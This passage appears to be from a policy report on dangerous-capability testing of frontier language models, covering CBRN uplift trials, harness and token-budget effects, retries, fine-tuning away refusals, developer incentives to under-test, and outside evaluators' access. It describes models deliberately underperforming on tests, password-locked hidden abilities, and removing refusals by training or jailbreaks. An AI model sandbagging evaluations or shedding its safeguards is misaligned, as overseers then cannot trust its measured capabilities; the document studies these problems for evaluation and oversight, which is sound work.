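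*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only a search engine, some used an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used it to revise the plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The researchers found material uplift only for radiological plans.

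That finding depends on a strict rule chosen in advance. On at least one measure of quality, the model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. This rule prevents false positives but causes more false negatives. For example, the model improved some non-scientific parts of revised plans in the chemical group, but this did not count as material uplift.

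Amazon then trained the model further, strengthened its content filters and tested it again under the same framework. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The conclusion that the capability is absent holds only for people about as skilled and persistent as the participants. The trial also could not show whether a highly rated plan would have worked, because nobody carried out any of the plans.

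The newest trial is much smaller. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used a new model, Beam, and ten used an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. The report acknowledges that the study is not statistically significant, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

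The data don't support that conclusion. One of ten people scored above zero, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of novices who could do so with Beam runs from 0.3% to 45%. The trial also had no group without an AI model, so it could not measure what either model adds to ordinary internet research. It is at most a weak comparison of Beam with Kimi K3.

Older null results have the same limits. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two of them. In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and non-significant advantage. An exercise by the think tank RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. Both results may have been correct for the models and users tested, but they are poor evidence about models released two years later.

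### When a positive result misleads

The argument at the start of this section assumes that a recorded success is a real one. In the illustrative example, the test wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless models. If that rate were 30%, the test would flag 24 harmless models along with the 12 capable ones, and a positive result would raise the probability that a model has the capability from 20% to only 33%.

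One cause is leaked test material, which OpenAI suspected in the case of ExploitBench. Kapoor and colleagues note that close paraphrases of test questions can also leak into training data. Human trials can have similar leaks. Some novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two of the tests posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those tests.

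Scoring can also be too generous. Gupta and colleagues used one supplementary measure that counted a conversation as technical instruction if any single response contained both an instruction word, such as "steps", and a scientific one, such as "gram". For each of the four kinds of weapon, between 96% and 98% of plans written with the model met this standard. A legal duty triggered by that measure alone would have applied to all four, although the researchers confirmed material uplift for only one. The original count of correct DNA fragments in the laboratory trial was also too generous, because it credited people who had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones.

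A test can also be accurate and still measure something other than the harm. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet participants in the laboratory trial who could use o3 were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. The test score therefore did not prove that novices could now produce viruses, though the trial was too weak to prove that they could not.

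The best remaining reason to trust positive results more than negative ones is that testers can usually check a suspicious success. They can write new questions, read the record of what the model did and repeat the run. In cybersecurity, they can launch the attack against a copy of the target to see whether it works. They have no such procedure for a failure, because the record may show one obstacle but not whether the model would succeed without it.

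Tests come closer to proving a dangerous capability in cybersecurity than in biology, because no responsible tester will check a plan for a biological weapon by carrying it out. Even a positive result in biology therefore depends on expert judgement.

### Rule-out tests

Testers can support a claim of absence better with a rule-out test than by repeating the dangerous task as many times as their budget allows. A rule-out test is easier than the dangerous task, so failing it is evidence that the model can't do the dangerous task either. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about handling viruses probably can't guide a novice through producing one.

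Easier tests help because a capable model should pass them often. Suppose a model could complete a dangerous task in 1% of attempts and one of the task's simpler steps in 30%. It would fail 60 attempts in a row at the whole task 55% of the time, but it would fail ten in a row at the simpler step less than 3% of the time. Ten attempts at the simpler step would thus give much better evidence than 60 at the whole task, and they would cost less.

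An easy test also requires less of the testers, because a model whose ability is far above the level of the test should pass even with mediocre prompting, unless it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that failure at an easier task rules out success at a dangerous one only if the dangerous task requires the ability to do the easier one. For example, a model might fail a test that asks it to design a piece of DNA from scratch but still help a novice with a weapon, if the novice could order the finished piece from a supplier and needed the model only for the later steps.

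Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think evaluators might be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, because the model might cause harm by a route that no human would take and that doesn't require the tested skill.

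### When models pass the rule-out tests

A rule-out test is useful only while models fail it. A model that passes has met one requirement for the dangerous task but may lack the others, so its developer can no longer use the test to rule out the capability, but the pass doesn't show that the model has it.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI made a similar decision in cybersecurity when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary High rating.

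Harder tests are worse at ruling out a capability. They take longer and cost more, so testers run them fewer times. They also have more steps at which a capable model can fail for an incidental reason, which lowers their sensitivity. The laboratory trial was much closer to the real danger than any question set, but even with 153 participants over eight weeks, its results were still consistent with a doubling of the success rate. The hardest possible test would be the dangerous act itself, which nobody is allowed to carry out.

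### Independent evidence and safety margins

Several weak tests can together support a stronger conclusion, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. In the illustrative example, one negative result lowered the probability of a capability from 20% to 9.5%. A second negative result, from a test with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, would lower it to 4.2%, and a third to 1.8%.

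This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If one team runs three tests using the same poor software, all three may miss the capability for the same reason, and the second and third negative results add almost no evidence. Negative results from different methods and testers would be more convincing, for example from a question set, an agent task run by an outside laboratory and a trial with human participants.

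The remaining protection is a wide safety margin. A model that scores 5% on tasks where the threshold is 60% is probably below the threshold even if the testers did a mediocre job. The right width depends on how wrong the measurement could be. The *Singapore Consensus* says that existing benchmarks and audits often lack validity, meaning they may not measure the intended ability or predict how a model behaves in real use. It adds that better measurement would reduce the need for large margins.

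A margin must also exceed whatever capability the model could gain before the next test. Barnett and Thiergart note that no method exists to predict how large that gain will be. A sharp jump could take a model from well below a threshold to above it before anyone tested it again.

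## How prompting, tools and scaffolding change the result

A model's score can rise without any change to the model. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, gave GPT-6 Astra the same puzzle games in two different harnesses. OpenAI had just rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. ARC-AGI-3 tests general reasoning, not weapons or hacking, but harnesses and other test conditions also affect dangerous-capability evaluations.

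The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performs in a test and how well it could perform for a capable user. If a developer's test produces a 20% success rate and a skilled attacker could reach 55% with the same model, the gap is 35 percentage points. Its size depends on the user, and nobody can observe it directly. Testers can only establish a minimum, by trying harder and getting a higher score.

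### Prompts and refusals

A prompt describes the task and what a good answer looks like. If the prompt is vague, a capable model may solve a different problem or stop at its first idea. Worked examples show the expected format and level of detail, and hints supply part of the reasoning.

Automatically rewriting the prompt can improve a model's results. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave an open coding model hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. After each failure, the model used the record of its attempt to add advice to the task instructions. This solved more puzzles than repeating the original instructions the same number of times, and it took only one extra call to the model per attempt. Without advice drawn from the failure, the model can make the same mistake again.

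Refusals also lower a model's score, because graders mark them the same as wrong answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20%. OpenAI's researchers then trained the model to comply and gave it extra practice in biology, after which it scored above the experts.

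The score of zero therefore reflected the model's refusals, a safeguard that anyone with the weights could remove. In the same researchers' hacking tests, the original model never refused, so removing the safeguard could not have raised those scores.

### Tools

Without tools, a model has to recall every fact and work out every calculation in text. A search engine lets it look things up, and a terminal lets it run code, see any error messages and try again. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about scientific ideas, accuracy on one family of tasks rose from near zero to about two-thirds once the models could use tools.

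A tool helps only if it supplies what the model lacks. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser for both biology and hacking. Browsing accounted for part of the improvement in biology. In the hacking tasks, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time and found something useful by browsing only 4% of the time.

### Scaffold and memory

A scaffold determines what a model can remember as it works. In ARC-AGI-3, the player explores unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, so it has to learn from its earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves as well, so the model had to work out each game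 afresh every turn.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens (word fragments).

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Its 99.9% score came from the Provider Adapter at a lower reasoning setting, and it still scored 96.7% there with reasoning switched off. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

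Such results are easy to misread. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. A regulator could make the same mistake when comparing a model with the most advanced ones under the EU AI Act. A company's model tested in a plain harness could look far behind an equally capable rival tested in a tuned one.

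ARC Prize now reports scores from both shared and tailored harnesses, since a shared harness gives a fairer comparison between companies and a tailored one shows more of what a model can do. For a danger threshold, the higher score is usually more relevant, because an attacker will use whichever scaffold works best. The attacker may not have to design that scaffold. Wei and colleagues had their coding model propose new workflows for itself, and some solved more puzzles at the first attempt than the original, although the results varied a lot from round to round.

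### Computation per attempt

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task, which limits costs and makes models easier to compare. An agent that reaches the cap fails even if it was making progress.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how token budgets affect results in cybersecurity tests. One test, a simulated network called The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. No model finished with a budget below 30 million, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

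AISI found a similar pattern in shorter hacking tasks, which it ran in parallel with tests by the security company Irregular. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

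The token budget also changes estimates of how long a task a model can handle. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. The longer estimate is less certain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, as it cautioned in May.

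AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most similar to a real attack.

Until late 2025, token caps mattered less because models tended to lose track of long tasks and gained little from a larger budget. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a cap that seemed reasonable when testers chose it can understate capability by more with each new model.

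Outside cybersecurity, the results are mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models in a single scaffold and compared their scores at the usual inference budget and at a larger one.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
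| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The researchers less than doubled the already generous budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, so the small gains on those benchmarks are unsurprising. HealthBench is more informative, because its scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

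AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, gains may be smaller in laboratory biology, where a model can't tell from its own text whether an experiment would work. Neither study tested this.

### Number of attempts

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of single attempts at a task. If a test instead allows 20 independent attempts and counts any success, the model's success rate rises to about 64%, because the chance of failing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

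The 64% figure matters when an attacker can recognise a success and retry easily. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can do both, because the exploit either works or it doesn't, and they can restore the program and start again. Retrying is harder on a live network. As Wei and colleagues point out, the network may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block the attacker's address, so later attempts may be less likely to succeed. For an attacker who gets only one try, 5% is the better figure.

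Retries also add little when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose a model gives a novice 20 laboratory protocols and one of them is correct. If the novice can't tell which one and has the materials to try only one, the chance of picking it is still 5%. Choosing the most common answer may not help either, since a model that is usually wrong may repeat the same wrong answer. Wallace and colleagues tried this method on multiple-choice questions about practical biological knowledge, and it did not raise the scores.

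Agents also have trouble recognising their own successes. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that agents could generate correct solutions but did not reliably select them. Having more candidates to choose from can even lower an agent's success rate. In one experiment in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a web-browsing agent's success rate fell from 83.3% to 80.6% when it generated and chose among eight times as many candidates.

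Counting a task as solved if any submitted answer is correct assumes that the user can tell which answer is correct. McFadyen and colleagues used this rule when they let models submit answers repeatedly, even in runs where the model was never told whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests.

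Calculating a model's score over 20 attempts from its score on one attempt assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that scores 5% on one attempt would reach 64% with 20 attempts if it had a 5% chance on every task, but would stay at 5% if it always solved the same 5 tasks in 100 and never solved the other 95. Real models are usually somewhere in between, so evaluators have to measure the effect of retries instead of calculating it from a single score.

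Wallace and colleagues measured how gpt-oss's success rate on professional-level hacking puzzles changed with the number of attempts. From that curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a 75% success rate. They thought a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

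More attempts may also leave less computation for each one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but the gains shrank until starting a new attempt helped more than continuing the old one. The best split depends on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten attempts instead of using it all on one, average success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose by less than three percentage points, and three of the newer models did worse.

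### Further training

Further training changes the model's weights, so strictly speaking it produces a modified model. It still counts as part of the elicitation gap because anyone with the weights can do it, usually for far less than the original training cost.

A short training run may reveal an ability that no ordinary prompt does. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough, even when they covered only part of the subject. Rewarding the model for good answers often worked too, but less reliably.

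Wei and colleagues trained a model on 33 of its own successful runs from one set of puzzles, and it then did better on puzzles it had not seen. Longer training made its solutions less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

The study also compared several methods of improving an agent on a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which costs less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of the test puzzles at the first attempt. The best method, rewriting the prompt between attempts, improved on this by more than 40%, which implies a success rate above 81%. Part of that gain came from having more attempts. The model was weak by 2026 standards and the puzzles were meant for teenagers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models, but the study shows that an attacker might need very little money.

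OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss assumed a much stronger attacker, who had technical expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Biology scores rose substantially, while hacking scores hardly changed. Every model OpenAI tested scored 0% on its simulated networks unless it received hints. Overall, the modified gpt-oss remained less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified versions did not reach High in either field, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

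Testing a fine-tuned model gives stronger evidence than testing the unmodified model, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets. Many of the failures in hacking came from poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too soon. A better scaffold might reduce those weaknesses without further training.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety prompts, which automated graders judged unreliably. A low score after fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the training went wrong. Testers can check for this by also measuring general ability, as OpenAI did with a set of difficult science questions.

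### A threshold crossed after release

If a regulatory threshold specifies a score but not the test conditions, whoever sets up the test can determine whether a model crosses it. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored at least 25% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold in the official harness, at 13.3%, and above it with OpenAI's settings, at 38.3%. AISI gives a cyber example in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million and so cross a threshold.

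A model may also be below a threshold at release and cross it six months later because somebody has published a better scaffold, or because cheaper tokens let more people afford long runs. Stelling and colleagues note in their study of company frameworks that better scaffolding can call for new safeguards even when the model's capabilities stay the same.

Some rules are poorly suited to scaffolds that improve after a model's release. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, but if a customer builds a better scaffold, the developer has arguably done neither. Testing under the American voluntary framework takes place before release, so it can't account for a scaffold that doesn't exist yet. The EU code of practice covers the problem more directly, because a signatory must update its Model Report if new tools make the model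 more capable, though it first has to find out about them.

A developer can't restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, even if a later evaluation finds more dangerous capabilities. It therefore has to allow for future scaffolds before release, when it knows least about them.

### Testing against a realistic attacker

The most direct way to narrow the gap is to test the model as a realistic attacker would use it, which signatories to the EU code are already expected to do. An evaluator can describe the attacker's money, skills, time and access to the model, then choose test conditions to match. The two attackers in this table are examples.

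| Test condition | Lone criminal using a hosted model | Well-funded group with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The best one available to the public | One built for the task |
| Computing budget | A few hundred dollars | A million dollars or more |
| Attempts | Many on local copies, few on live targets | Hundreds on copies of the target |
| Further training | None, unless the provider sells it | Extensive, with specialist data |

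For a capability threshold, testers should remove refusals in both cases, since a later jailbreak might do the same.

Even a lone criminal may be able to afford more attempts and tokens than a typical test allows. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so 20 attempts would cost roughly $200. An evaluator who allowed only one attempt at 2.5 million tokens could underestimate what this person might do.

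### Margins and retests

Testers can't reproduce everything an attacker might try, so they also need a safety margin. The rate at which scores rise with more tokens can help them set one. Suppose a model solves 14% of a set of attack tasks with 5 million tokens and 19% with 10 million. If each further doubling also adds 5 points, an attacker who uses 80 million tokens would solve about 34%. If the threshold is 30%, the developer should treat the model as having crossed it, even though its highest measured score is 19%.

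The estimate could be too high if the curve flattens, or too low if a new scaffold raises scores. AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend increasing attempts and steps until scores level off, and showing that they have, although a different scaffold may still raise them.

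A margin also goes out of date, so developers need to retest after release. Retests at fixed intervals, such as the six-monthly updates in the EU code, are easy to schedule and enforce, but a major improvement in tools could go untested for months. Retesting whenever tools improve avoids that delay, although someone has to decide which improvements count. A rule could list these, such as a public scaffold that clearly beats the one in the original test, a large fall in the cost of running the model, or a new way for customers to fine-tune it.

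Developers could avoid repeating every test each time by keeping a set of tasks that the model narrowly failed and running those first with the new tools. If the model still failed them all, developers could wait for the next scheduled retest. If it began to pass some, they would have reason to run a full evaluation.

### When elicitation goes too far

Developers can object that testers who keep trying long enough will make any model look dangerous. With enough expert hints, specialist training data and purpose-built software, even a mediocre model might complete an attack, but the score would then mostly reflect that help. Wei and colleagues excluded outside knowledge from their experiments for this reason. ARC Prize likewise says that runs in which Astra could write and execute its own code measure the model and its tools together.

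Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one Anthropic experiment, in which AI agents built a compiler, at about $20,000, and evaluators can't repeat such work hundreds of times. If every doubling of the budget adds the same few points to the score, each gain costs twice as much as the one before.

More effort doesn't always make a model look more dangerous. After OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically for hacking, the model still scored 0% on simulated networks unless it received hints. HealthBench scores barely changed with a much larger budget, and the web agent got worse with more candidates to choose from. A score that stays low after a serious attempt to raise it is useful evidence for the developer.

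Evaluators can solve much of the remaining problem by matching their effort to a stated attacker. They can stop once they have used the resources that attacker would have, and leave out help the attacker could not get. They can also give an older model the same scaffold and hints. If it does just as well, the new model adds little danger. This comparison is fair only if both models get the same effort. In OpenAI's study they did not, because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models.

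Intensive elicitation doesn't have to cover every task. Kapoor and colleagues point out that evaluators need large samples to estimate average performance, but not to find out what a model can do at its best. A developer could run a broad set of cheap tests, then spend most of its budget on the few tasks closest to the threshold.

Someone still has to decide which attacker a test should simulate. Testing with a lone criminal's resources is cheap but reveals little about what a foreign intelligence service could do, while assuming the intelligence service's resources could lead to expensive safeguards on models that few people could misuse. Test scores can't settle this choice, but outsiders can dispute it if the developer or regulator publishes it. The developer or regulator would also have to revise the description of the attacker regularly, because a lone criminal with a few hundred dollars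 will be able to buy longer runs and more attempts as token prices fall.

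## Why developers, evaluators and models may produce low scores

Even careful, honest testers can miss a capability. Attaching a legal duty to a high score also gives the developer running the test a reason to prefer a low one. Outside evaluators may lack the access or independence to correct for this, and the model may behave differently in a test than in use.

### How a duty changes the test

Suppose a developer must add expensive safeguards and delay a release by two months if its model scores at least 60% on a set of attack tasks. The developer then has a financial incentive to keep the score low. A simple scaffold, a low token cap, a narrow set of tasks or an early version of the model would each make that score less likely, and the developer could defend any of these choices as a way to save time or money.

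A developer can bias results downward, even if it runs every test honestly, by checking high scores more carefully than low ones. A developer that gets a surprisingly high score has good reason to look for leaked questions or faulty grading, as OpenAI did after Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. It has less reason to check whether a broken tool caused a low score. Suppose each run of a test has a 60% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the developer accepts any low result, but repeats the test after a high one and keeps the second result, it ends up above the threshold only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

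Testing too early can also produce low scores. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a model can change significantly in the last 20 business days before release. Evaluators who start early may therefore test a different version from the one the public gets. If that version is weaker, the company benefits when a lower score avoids triggering costly regulatory requirements.

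### Evidence of under-testing

There is little public evidence that developers deliberately under-test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) warns that a developer could train a model to do badly on dangerous-capability tests, and that some developers might have an incentive to do so. No confirmed case appears to have become public since.

There is better evidence that developers control the conditions of outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers share non-public information, they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with each of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in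 the EU code.

These facts show that developers have the opportunity to under-test, but their motive is only inferred. A company racing a competitor might allow only a week for testing even if it had no preference about the result. Both Claude models also came out in 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect and before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Nobody seems to have compared how thoroughly developers tested before and after those dates, which would be the most direct way to learn whether legal triggers weaken tests.

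Developers that write their own thresholds can change the threshold instead of weakening the test. A law that fixed the threshold would remove that option and might increase the pressure to weaken the test.

### Reasons to test well

Developers also gain from high scores. OpenAI published a detailed explanation of how two settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a reasoning benchmark, because a high score helps sell the model. Companies defending their networks will pay for the same cybersecurity skills that call for safeguards. The commercial incentive is probably weaker for biological weapons. Drug companies want a model that understands viruses, but no legitimate customer wants a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

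Some recent decisions also suggest that developers don't always under-test. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, and it rated Astra Critical after its own experts worked hard to get attacks out of the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. However, these companies had mostly set the consequences of a high score themselves. They might test less willingly if a high score could take a model off the market.

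The effect of liability is harder to predict. A thorough evaluation creates a record that a plaintiff can use, as California might in its lawsuit against OpenAI, so a company might decide it is safer not to run one. But a company that skipped an obvious test would struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen the harm.

Reputation is a stronger incentive to avoid misleadingly low scores when outsiders are likely to discover them. Once a company releases a model, thousands of security researchers can try it, and they may soon discover that its cyber score was misleadingly low. If the company uses the model only internally, outsiders may never find out.

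### Three levels of access

Outside evaluators can correct a developer's weak test only if they can do more than an ordinary customer. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. The last column of the table summarises the kinds of false negative each level could reduce.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | False negatives it could reduce |
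|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send prompts, read the answers and the model's written reasoning, and test versions without refusals or filters | Basic facts about training data, tools, safeguards and internal tests | Refusals or filters hide an ability |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Fine-tune the model and see how probable it considers each possible next token | Detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | Prompting does not bring out an ability, or it appears too rarely to show up in a sample |
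| AL3 ("white-box") | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity | Full internal test reports, and details of the training data and scaffold | No prompt reveals an ability, the model underperforms on purpose, or the developer's own tests contain mistakes |

AL1 includes a version of the model that does not refuse, so evaluators would not mistake refusals for ignorance, as they could have with gpt-oss's biology score. The written reasoning can also show that a model worked out an answer and then withheld it.

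AL2 helps evaluators detect rare successes, which a small sample can easily miss. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 1% of the time, evaluators with access to its probabilities can read that 1% directly. Reading probabilities is less useful for a long hacking task, in which success depends on thousands of successive choices, but fine-tuning can help by teaching the model to use the tools properly.

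The benefits of AL3 are the least certain. Researchers have used internal access to find hidden behaviour and possible sandbagging in models with public weights, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model.

All three levels allow at least 20 business days, and no company appeared to have given evaluators more than that. The EU code requires "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum the code requires and AL2 as the current state of the art, but the Commission can interpret the code differently.

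Deeper access also creates risks. An evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a real attack, or work out parts of the model's secret design from its output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements, and that AL2 is already feasible.

### What evaluators received in 2026

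METR (2026) lists what OpenAI gave it to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June: the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access is close to AL1. METR does not list fine-tuning or token probabilities, which AL2 would add.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had also needed approval for an earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

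Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work that evaluators produce using those models. An evaluator who found a dangerous capability before release would therefore need OpenAI's written approval to publish the finding. The excerpts make an exception for disclosures required by law, so a statute requiring evaluators to report such findings to a regulator could override the restriction.

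### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Unlike outside evaluators who get a week of API access, evaluators working inside a company could see which tests it considered and rejected.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the two companies then sought strict control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek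 approval rights over whole reports.

On 16 November OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical feasibility reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees the team may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

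Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, lasting six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff can read selected internal evaluations and many transcripts, and can request more access during the project, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

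Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

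The larger limitation for capability triggers is that the four projects mainly test whether models are aligned with their developer's intentions and whether safeguards and monitoring work. They might catch a model that underperforms on purpose, but they aren't designed to show whether OpenAI's biology or cyber tests made it too easy for a model to fail. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

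Access is also of little use to evaluators who don't have enough time. After the Hugging Face hack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

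### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline payment. It says that payment never depends on the results. This policy removes the most direct incentive to report low scores, but an assessor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI.

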